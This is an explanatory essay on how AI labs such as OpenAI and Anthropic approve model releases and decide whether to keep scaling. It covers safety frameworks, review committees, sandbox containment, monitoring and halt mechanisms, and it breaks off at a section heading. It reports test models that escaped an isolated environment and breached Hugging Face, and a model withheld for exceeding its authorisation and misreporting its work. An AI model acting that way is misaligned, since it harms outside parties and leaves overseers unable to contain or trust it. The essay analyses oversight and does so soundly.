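# Who decides whether an AI lab keeps scaling, and who approves each model release

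## Two decisions: releasing one model and continuing to build stronger ones

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The few companies that build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are usually called AI labs. Each lab makes two kinds of safety decision. Release approval determines whether a specific model may go to people outside the lab, and on what terms. The programme decision determines whether the lab continues, slows or stops building more capable models. A lab can refuse to release a model but keep training a stronger one, or release a model and build nothing beyond it. In September 2026 OpenAI made one decision of each kind within about a week. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reported that the company had paused training of its most advanced models and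 then delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

### How a lab makes a model

Labs get stronger models mainly by scaling, which means using more computing power, data and training for each successive model. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that the company learned this around 2017, after several of its research projects had kept improving as they grew, and that it then sought far more computing power than it had planned for. Pachocki says new algorithms matter too, but that researchers mostly find them while scaling, and that computing power helps them do so.

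Labs build models through training runs, each a continuous process in which a model learns. In the first phase, pre-training, the model learns to predict text and other data. The Decoder's 2024 article *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* summarises an interview in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the process. He said that pre-training can take months and use tens of thousands of specialised chips, that people then score the model's answers to steer further training, and that the lab and outside groups then test for safety problems. Much of the later training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success.

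Nobody can predict a model's abilities from the plan for its training run. Pachocki calls large runs experiments, whose results sometimes surprise the people conducting them and become harder to interpret as the systems grow more capable.

Once a model works well enough, the lab's own staff and systems begin to use it, which is called internal deployment. The word "deployment" is used inconsistently, however. The blog post *Staged release* counts use inside the lab as "deployment" and reserves "release" for use by outsiders. Other texts, including *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), use "deployment decisions" to mean decisions about release. A policy that promises tests "before deployment" may therefore mean before staff first use the model, or only before customers do.

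### The decision points in one model's life

A lab faces five decisions about any single model, in this order:

1. Start the run. The lab commits chips, staff and months of work to a model whose abilities it can only forecast. At the end of November 2026 Anthropic put off this step for its next frontier model. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reported that the company had moved the start from November to January to improve its security and its work on alignment, the effort to make a model act as people intend.

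2. Continue at a checkpoint. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model partway through training. Staff can test it and then carry on, stop, or strengthen the safeguards, which are the measures that reduce the chance of harm from a model, such as security, monitoring and training it to refuse dangerous requests. In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, the company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally that would be a safety case: a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI described this as an aspiration.

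3. Use the model internally. Labs do so for weeks or months before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) the company treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next.

4. Release it. Approval need not be a plain yes or no. The lab can admit a few users first, or withhold some functions, or keep the model on its own servers instead of publishing its weights, the numbers that determine how it works. As *Staged release* recounts, OpenAI spread the release of its GPT-2 model over nine months of 2019, from a version with 124 million parameters in February to one with 1.5 billion in November, and used the intervals to look for problems.

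5. Withdraw it. A lab that runs the model on its own computers can switch it off for everyone. After publishing the weights it has lost that option, because other people hold copies.

Many labs set conditions for these decisions in a safety framework, a published policy linking what their models can do to the protections they must have in place. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Its list of shared features includes conditions for halting development and schedules for testing models during training and before and after deployment. The usual trigger is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which the lab must add protections. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, OpenAI commits not to deploy it until it has sufficiently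 reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, the company also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

### Decisions about the programme

Some of a lab's decisions extend beyond any single model, including whether to build another generation at all, how fast to increase its computing power, and how much of its research to hand to AI.

The oldest question is whether to build AI at all. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls wondering whether to work in the field, and came to think that *how* people build AI matters as much as whether they do. Amodei now considers a stop infeasible and undesirable (quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*), but adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely. That condition applies to all of a lab's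 work, so a lab could violate it even if no model failed a test. On speed, Pachocki holds that confidence in safety has to limit scaling, and that today's voluntary frameworks should become mandatory standards for continued development.

Whether to hand research to AI is the newest of the three questions and the one that has changed fastest. Labs now use AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, to write code and run experiments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. People at the company still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". Anthropic has set itself a small limit. According to Qatar Day's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training to Strengthen Safety Measures* (2026), it will wait 14 days after training a frontier model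 before using it to help develop a more advanced successor.

The two kinds of decision overlap when a lab decides whether to start a training run. Each run concerns one model, but a lab that refused every run would have stopped scaling, whatever it called this. A pause, meaning a deliberate stop to some or all training or testing, can likewise apply to a single run or to everything, with or without a stated condition for resuming. The decisions can still be distinguished by what the decision-maker has to consider, because someone approving a run or a release can consider only that model, while someone deciding whether to keep scaling has to consider what building successively stronger models will lead to.

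OpenAI drew much of this distinction early, in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). The company wrote that public standards were important for when a developer should stop a training run, judge a model safe to release, or pull a model from use. It also supported independent audits before release. It was more tentative about oversight of continuing to build stronger models, writing that "at some point" it might be important to have independent review before training begins, and for the most advanced developers to agree to limit how fast they increase the computing power used for new models. OpenAI did not set a standard for any of these decisions in the document.

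### Why sound release approvals can add up to an unsound programme

A lab may examine every model honestly, release only those that deserve it, and still run a reckless programme, partly because a model can do harm before anyone considers releasing it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists three ways this can happen: staff misuse the model, outsiders steal it, or the model itself takes harmful actions. The third happened in the summer of 2026, when two models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and breached another company, Hugging Face, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. A stricter release review would not have prevented this, because the models were still being tested. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*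 (2026) that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

Labs also use internal models for work that matters more than most customers' tasks. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists AI research, generating training data, safety research and evaluating models. If a flawed model helps train and test its successor, the successor could inherit the flaw, and the people reviewing it for release would be relying on tests the flawed model helped run. Outsiders see little of this internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that legal duties apply mainly when a developer releases a system externally, although newer rules in California, New York and the European Union address risks from internal use.

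Then there is accumulation. Imagine a lab that releases five models in succession. Its reviewers estimate the chance that each will cause a catastrophe at 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 per cent, and the lab's rule forbids any release that carries more than 2 per cent. (The figures are invented.) All five pass. To find the risk of the whole series, multiply together the chances that each model causes no catastrophe:

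0.999 × 0.998 × 0.996 × 0.992 × 0.984 ≈ 0.969

The chance of at least one catastrophe across the five releases is about 3.1 per cent, roughly one and a half times the 2 per cent limit that each release met. Had the lab applied that limit to the whole series, the first four models would have accounted for about 1.5 per cent, and the lab could have released the fifth only by cutting that model's risk from 1.6 per cent to about 0.5 per cent.

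The multiplication assumes independence, meaning that one model causing a catastrophe doesn't change the chance that another will. Real models from one lab share methods, data and staff, so the assumption is doubtful. If the failures overlap completely, so that the fifth model fails in every case where an earlier one would have, the total drops to 1.6 per cent, the largest single figure. If no two failures can occur together, the total is the sum of the five estimates, 3.1 per cent. So if the five estimates are right, dependence can lower the total but hardly raise it.

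Errors shared by all the estimates are a worse problem. If the reviewers use the same tests each time and those tests understate every risk by a factor of three, the true total is about 9 per cent. The last two releases would then have exceeded the 2 per cent limit without anyone noticing.

No lab can measure such probabilities to a tenth of a per cent. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls comprehensive risk models extremely difficult to develop, especially for a general-purpose technology, and suggests using risk limits indirectly, to help set the capability thresholds that govern release. The arithmetic still shows that a limit on each release doesn't cap the total risk across releases, and at least one proposal tries to address this. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) treats a developer's risk tolerance as a budget shared across all its development. A lab that wanted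 to improve coding ability, for example, would assign more of the budget to the risk of cyberattacks and have less for other risks.

Comparisons between labs can also hide how risk accumulates. A lab may judge a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to that already posed by other developers' models. If a rival has just released a similar model, the marginal risk looks close to zero. The rival can reason the same way about its own next model, so the total risk can grow substantially through releases that each seem to add a negligible amount.

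By the time a model comes up for release, financial commitments have narrowed the lab's choices. The lab has paid for the chips and the months of training, and it may have told investors and customers what to expect. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock market listing in November 2026, according to KTVU, and a company that has raised that much from investors will find it hard to stop building. Reviewers can delay, restrict or refuse a model, but they cannot undo the decision to build it. A model they refuse remains on the lab's computers, where staff can use it and thieves can try to steal it.

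Labs also tend to use the computing power they already own. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* that when it restricted its Astra models in August 2026, the chips allocated to them in the training workloads it analysed fell by 59.2 per cent within a week, while its allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent. The rise offset about 85 per cent of the fall. One week at one company is thin evidence, but OpenAI concluded from it that discussions about the pace of AI should cover what happens to the computing power that a restriction frees.

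### Could release approval be enough?

The best argument for relying on release approval is that reviewers have an actual model to examine. They can run it, attack it, measure what it can do and check whether the safeguards hold. A programme decision is about models that do not yet exist, and OpenAI conceded in its 2023 statement that most expert predictions in the field have been wrong. It also said that releasing weaker systems first lets developers and the public find out what goes wrong while the stakes are still fairly low. One can also argue that a strict release gate already governs the programme, because a company would not spend billions on a model that it expects never to sell.

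A model that speeds up a lab's own research repays part of its cost even if the lab never sells it. The threat of a refused release therefore does less to deter a lab from building stronger models than it would to deter an ordinary business from developing a product, and it deters labs less as they hand more tasks to their agents.

A model can also become more capable after its developer has finished testing it, so what the developer approves for release is not fixed. *Position*, a 2026 paper by Goemans, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists ways this can happen. Users can let the model compute for longer on each problem, build software that gives it tools, or connect it to data the developer never had. One technique that uses longer computation brought Qwen3-4B, a small open model, level with the much stronger o3-mini. Developers can anticipate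 only some of these gains. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that a safety case cannot rule out risks nobody has thought of, so relying on one may create a false sense of safety.

Goemans and colleagues expect model testing to remain important but want other measures beside it, including oversight of the organisation that builds the models. That seems right, and not only because tests have weaknesses. The decision whether to keep building stronger models should depend mostly on facts about things other than the model being tested. Pachocki's strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that defenders will need them against other people's AI, and whether they will depends on what those people are doing. The argument for slowing down also rests on facts that a release reviewer doesn't examine. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, holds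 that investment in preventing risks is no longer enough and that labs must improve capabilities more slowly so that prevention can keep up. Judging that claim requires comparing how fast capabilities and safeguards are improving, which a test of one model on one date can't measure.

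## How a release is approved inside a lab, step by step

Before OpenAI releases a model, a group of its leaders reviews two written reports, one on what the model can do and one on the safeguards around it. The group then advises the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, who makes the final decision. OpenAI describes this procedure in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025).

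OpenAI is replacing that framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI had concluded the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. In late September OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices for training runs. In November it still rated its newest models by version 2's High and Critical levels, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). This section therefore starts with version 2 and the checks OpenAI has added since.

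### From automated tests to a Capabilities Report

OpenAI's review procedure applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an earlier review already deals with the risks. It covers every frontier model the company plans to release, as well as agents that only staff will use if they are a substantial advance on earlier systems. A major change in how OpenAI offers an existing model, such as publishing its weights, can trigger a new review. A minor update usually doesn't, unless the model's abilities have jumped unexpectedly.

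Reviewers look for three dangerous abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research so much that humans can't keep track of it. OpenAI chose these because each could cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It handles political persuasion through its usage rules instead.

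OpenAI begins testing with what it calls scalable evaluations, which are automated tests that staff can repeat for each model. These measure stand-ins for the dangerous ability, since a lab can't let a model attack a real power station. OpenAI decides in advance what score on each test would suggest that the model has reached a threshold. The biology tests cover five stages of making and using a weapon, from the first idea to releasing it, and include questions such as how to rescue a laboratory process that has gone wrong.

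OpenAI staff try to get as much out of the model as a determined attacker could. They use its most powerful settings, the best software tools available and a version that almost never refuses. Even so, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Staff then write a Capabilities Report containing the scores and anything that affects how to interpret them.

The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, whose members come from different parts of the company. OpenAI's leadership appoints them for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes the final decision when the Group needs one. The Group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper study, such as laboratory trials or attacks by human experts. It doesn't have to follow the scores mechanically and may discount a test it considers unreliable.

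In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tightened security around Astra, a model it was preparing, before it knew whether the model had reached Critical in cybersecurity. A model at that level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that after a few days of tests it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. On 1 September, after more testing, it confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra*. Astra was the first model OpenAI had designated Critical. OpenAI did not say in the August post whether the Safety Advisory Group had made the determination, although that is the Group's job under the framework.

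### The Safeguards Report and the final decision

If a model has crossed a threshold, the Group needs to know whether the safeguards are good enough. Staff answer that in a Safeguards Report, which OpenAI introduced in 2025 to give more detail on how it designs safeguards and verifies that they work, according to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Staff list the ways this release could lead to severe harm and match each to the safeguards against it. They give evidence of how well those safeguards work, estimate the remaining risk, and note any weaknesses in the information.

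OpenAI treats malicious users and models that might do harm on their own initiative as separate problems. For malicious users, the company might argue that the model refuses dangerous requests even when people try to trick it, or that monitors will catch abuse before it reaches a serious scale. It can also limit access to trusted users. For harm the model might initiate, the company might argue that the model can't act alone, or that it has no access to anything it could use to do damage. Many releases reuse earlier safeguards, so a new report may add little new information.

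The Group then makes one of three findings:

- It is confident that the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and recommends release.
- It wants further evidence that the safeguards work.
- It finds the safeguards insufficient, and recommends better ones or a different form of release.

None of these is a permanent refusal. OpenAI also asks the Group to make its requests as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk.

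OpenAI gives no figure for how much safeguards must reduce risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, so the document commits OpenAI to little. The objection is fair because staff choose what counts as a passing result for each safeguard, and two careful groups could read the same report and reach opposite findings.

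The Group also considers what other developers have released. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

The Group sends all its recommendations to the chief executive or a designee, who decides whether to release the model and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the Group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can examine the decision, and the board can reverse it. For major releases, OpenAI publishes its test results and its reasons for going ahead, with some redactions.

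### A second framework, for regulators

In May 2026 OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets its legal duties, mainly under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework defines serious harm far more broadly than the Preparedness Framework does. It includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, though OpenAI calls its work on manipulation exploratory.

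Under this framework, OpenAI deploys a model only if its remaining risk is within acceptable levels, adding safeguards to reduce the risk where necessary. For a model within those levels, the company writes down why the risk is acceptable and what could foreseeably make that reasoning fail. This is useful because staff then know in advance what should make them reopen the decision.

The document creates no new approver for releases. For details of who decides, OpenAI refers readers to its Preparedness Framework, which it said at publication was still the foundation of its approach. The one addition is that the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees these risks for EU purposes. OpenAI applies the process to models it has released but only "in some cases" to internal ones, where the concern is that a model might get around human oversight.

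### The staged reviews of November 2026

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI described what it checks in the safety reviews between research, internal deployment and release. These checks begin well before anyone proposes to release a model.

During research the model works in sandboxes, closed computing environments with no live internet access. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out of them. According to EconoTimes, monitors follow everything a frontier research model does, and staff can stop its output within 35 seconds of ordering a halt. The output also stops if the system that carries out such orders fails. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI estimated its new monitoring needed roughly 20 per cent more computing power on the work it covered.

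Before employees can use the model for practical work, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Employees may then give it access to the internet and company systems. Before public release, staff run more safety tests and study the alerts from internal use. Outside parties also test the most capable models and the protections against misuse.

The review before internal deployment deserves more attention than it usually gets. Reviewers decide whether a model can move from a contained environment to one with access to the internet and the company's own systems. Nobody has yet seen how the model behaves in ordinary work, so they have less evidence than reviewers will have when the lab considers release. OpenAI's rationale is to rely on containment while it is least sure of a model's alignment, and to rely more on alignment once the model has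 broader access. That makes sense only if the alignment tests at the point of transfer are good.

OpenAI has not said who conducts or signs these reviews. It wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee. This wording allows a model to enter internal use without the Group examining it. For a release under the Preparedness Framework, the Group's assessment is part of the procedure, though leadership can decide without it.

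### Anthropic and the other labs

Anthropic used to have a procedure much like OpenAI's. In 2024 it introduced separate reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, and OpenAI acknowledged the similarity when it adopted its own reports. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from 8 July, contains no step-by-step procedure for approving an individual release.

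At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out its scaling policy, approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models based on the company's risk assessments. Every three to six months, Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report covering its models as a group. The chief executive and the officer both approve the report and decide together on any resulting deployment or development plans. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, must also approve the report.

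Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on a schedule, so it may release a model between two of them. If that model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks the company has already analysed publicly, Anthropic promises to publish an analysis of it. It has a similar duty for internal models, and must publish within 30 days of determining that a model's potential for dangerous misbehaviour or automated research significantly exceeds that of earlier models. Staff are already using the model by then, so the analysis can only explain the decision to let them use it.

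The policy has no rule for settling a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer. It also doesn't specify who appoints the officer, and an officer whom the chief executive can replace will find it hard to refuse. If the officer commits misconduct, Anthropic staff can report it to a member of the board.

Other developers have promised oversight in more general terms, without identifying the person who approves a release. METR lists accountability, meaning an intention to set up internal and external oversight, among the common elements of safety policies, but adds that each policy is unique. Microsoft's framework of February 2025 gave the final decision to the executives responsible for its AI governance programme, or to their delegates. Meta's framework from the same month left it to senior decision-makers. In September 2025 Google DeepMind required a corporate governance body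 to accept the safety case before releasing a model that had reached one of its thresholds. It also extended such reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. xAI, the predecessor of SpaceXAI, said in August 2025 that it intended to appoint an owner for each major risk, which is a different job from approving a release.

For OpenAI and Anthropic the roles are clear enough to set side by side. "Not stated" marks a gap in the company's own account.

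| Procedure | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can block | Is internal deployment covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designee | Chief executive or designee; the board can reverse the decision | Partly: significant internal agents, large-scale internal use at High in cybersecurity, and all development at Critical |
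| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Safety Advisory Group, with outside experts where available | As in the Preparedness Framework | As in the Preparedness Framework | In some cases, where a model might get around oversight |
| OpenAI, staged reviews (November 2026) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated, though a model cannot advance without a review | Yes, before employees use the model for practical work |
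| Anthropic, individual deployment decision (July 2026) | Not stated | Responsible Scaling Officer approves | Responsible Scaling Officer, by withholding approval | Not stated separately |
| Anthropic, Risk Report (July 2026) | Internal experts draft the report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Not stated if the two disagree | Only models with significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports |
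| Anthropic, Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk | Internal experts draft the report | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve | Board or Trust, by withholding approval | As for other Risk Reports |

### How approval goes wrong

The most obvious weakness is that OpenAI's leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice or decide without it. Leadership also appoints the Group's members and can decline to reappoint them after a year. The argument for this arrangement is that one person is answerable for the result, while a committee that could stall a launch indefinitely would have power without responsibility. But the same person is also answerable for revenue, and the public may never learn that the Group objected. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for a release but not the Group's recommendation, although employees can ask for a summary of it.

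A lab can still decide not to release a model after following this procedure. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, and its head of safety systems told CBS News that this was because the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on reporting its work to users.

A launch date can also limit the time for testing. OpenAI wrote version 2 partly to cope with more frequent releases, so automated tests come first and deeper studies follow only if the Group wants them. The framework sets no minimum testing period, and OpenAI promises tests by outside organisations only when they are "available and feasible". Three days before a launch, the Group can still ask for a laboratory study that takes three months, but it will know that this means delaying the release. The best remedy is to assume that a model has crossed a threshold until tests show otherwise, as OpenAI did for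 Astra. A shortage of time then counts against release. This works only if the safeguards for the higher level are ready.

The quality of the reports also depends on the people who prepare them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

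A lab can also end up writing rules for a model after the model exists. In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, and that it would halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Astra reached Critical before the update. OpenAI set out stronger protections in separate posts and paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet them. Those measures may have been sensible, but OpenAI was deciding what to require of Astra while Astra was awaiting approval, which is when a lab is most tempted to set easy requirements.

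Under version 2, OpenAI reviews a model during development, before release, if its forecasts suggest that the model could already pose a severe risk at that stage. These early reviews depend on the forecasts, and in July 2026 a forecast was wrong. Constantin reported that OpenAI's monitoring was not running on the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to what Pachocki told reporters, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

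A dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, concerned one of the few rules in version 2 that cover internal use. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity. For "large-scale internal deployment" at that level, the framework calls for safeguards against misalignment, in case the model acts against its developers' intentions. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had gone ahead without them and had therefore broken California's law, which requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and read it as requiring the safeguards only when a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy.

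OpenAI lists the misalignment safeguards as a requirement for High cyber models and attaches no condition about autonomy, which supports the critics. OpenAI's own reading has some support too, because its explanation of the danger describes models that could escape its controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The critics have the better reading, since a limit on the requirement would naturally appear in the requirement itself. OpenAI's answer also has a practical weakness, because exempting models that lack long-range autonomy is only as reliable as the test for that ability. The company classes long-range autonomy as a research category, which means it either can't yet measure the ability rigorously or doesn't consider it a direct danger by itself.

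OpenAI was also interpreting a rule that applied to itself. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group settles doubts about which models the framework covers, and the chief executive makes the final decision, so an outsider who disagrees has to turn to the state. A similar complaint would now be based on the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI has designated as the document California's law requires and which has no equivalent of the disputed line.

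## How a lab decides whether to keep scaling

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have written rules that could delay work on a dangerous model. None has published a general rule for deciding whether, or how fast, to build another generation of models. Anthropic came closest with a promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, and it withdrew that promise in February 2026.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

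Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, calling it a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks.

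Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was the last version to contain the pause rule. The rule applied if a model became capable enough to need ASL-3 protections, a tier of measures against misuse and against theft by criminals and other non-state attackers, and Anthropic couldn't introduce them immediately. Staff would then track the abilities of any newer model during pre-training, comparing it with the earlier model by effective compute, which combines the computation in a training run with improvements in algorithms. If the newer model matched or surpassed the earlier one, Anthropic would pause the newer model's training until it had the ASL-3 security measures ready and had established that they were sufficient.

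Anthropic could resume training once its protections against theft met the standard, even if its safeguards against misuse were unfinished. A model still in training has weights that someone could steal, but no customers who could misuse it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the safeguards met the standard, and they had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead.

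The promise always had an exception. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic said in the first version that it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival heading for imminent global catastrophe. In version 2, the company widened the exception so that it could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. If Anthropic did this, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Many readers still took the pause commitment as binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

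*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains why Anthropic dropped the commitment. One difficulty was judging whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory trials gave ambiguous results, and stronger models existed before the trials finished. The company also wrote that American politics had turned against regulation, and that a single company might be unable to build the strongest protections. It cited the research institute RAND, which had judged security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

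Competition was the main reason, however. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company therefore split its policy into what it will do whatever its rivals do, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections, and what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it will not promise to do alone.

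Version 2.2 required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks from models with goals of their own, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but that ruling it out was becoming increasingly difficult. Two weeks later, it replaced the threshold with a much higher one. Anthropic was still working on the subject and had just published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. But a threshold does little to constrain a lab that can remove it as its models get close.

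In version 3.1 of its policy, from April 2026, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought fit. It accurately described this as a clarification, since any company may stop work on its own product. The addition makes clear that the new policy doesn't commit Anthropic to continuing, but it doesn't require anyone to stop.

### The commitments that remain

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still contains some promises to delay, all of which depend on what competitors do:

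- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will imminently have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, the company will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.
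- If a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay anything.

Anthropic counts a model as "highly capable" if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. A model also qualifies if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research, and looks likely to accelerate further. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the speed means fitting two such years of progress into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81.

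In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed the second test. Under the change, the threshold does not count as crossed if progress is steady or slowing overall, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. The test is meant to detect the start of a runaway process, in which AI improves AI ever faster, and Anthropic reasons that a steady rate isn't one. This is a sensible definition of that process, but it would trigger a delay very late, because the models responsible for a doubling are already in use by the time a lab can observe it.

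Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals for its safety work. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met one goal early. By October 2026 it had built an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters, a goal set for January 2027. Anthropic grades itself on these goals. If it misses one, it must discuss the failure in its next Risk Report, but it doesn't have to hold back its next training run.

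### Risk Reports

The Risk Report is now Anthropic's main explanation of why it is still building AI models. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, and each describes the situation on a fixed date no more than 30 days before publication. The report covers every model publicly available on that date, plus internal models that pose significantly greater risks than the models in earlier reports. It always includes models that staff use for large-scale research without human direction.

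For each type of catastrophe, Anthropic sets out how the harm could happen, what its models can do, and how well its safeguards work. It then estimates the risk that remains and gives an overall rating. Readers can therefore see the models' risks together, which separate release documents don't allow. Anthropic must also say whether its decisions to put models into internal use since the previous report still look reasonable.

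The risk-benefit determination is the part of the report that bears most directly on scaling. In it, Anthropic has to explain whether the benefits of its work justify the risks it has identified, and if so why. Anthropic has set no limit on the risk and no method for weighing it against the benefits, so the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approve the report, can reach any conclusion they are prepared to defend in public.

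If Anthropic considers the industry's total risk high and justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its own contribution is small, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its assessment, describe the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These requirements and the extra approvals by the board and the Trust are useful, but they give the company a reason to rate the absolute risk as low, since it can then avoid both. The old policy had a similar flaw. As Williams and Freund also note, a lab that must pause when it crosses a threshold has a reason not to announce that it has.

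Outside review is compulsory in two cases. The first is when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed information that readers would need to judge its conclusions. The second is when the Trust requests a review, although that review may stay private. In a voluntary review, METR (2026) assessed the section on automated research in the February 2026 report and published its assessment in May. In formal reviews, reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment. By then, the chief executive and the officer have already approved the report, so a critical review could more easily influence the next decision than the current one. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report.

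### The report of August 2026

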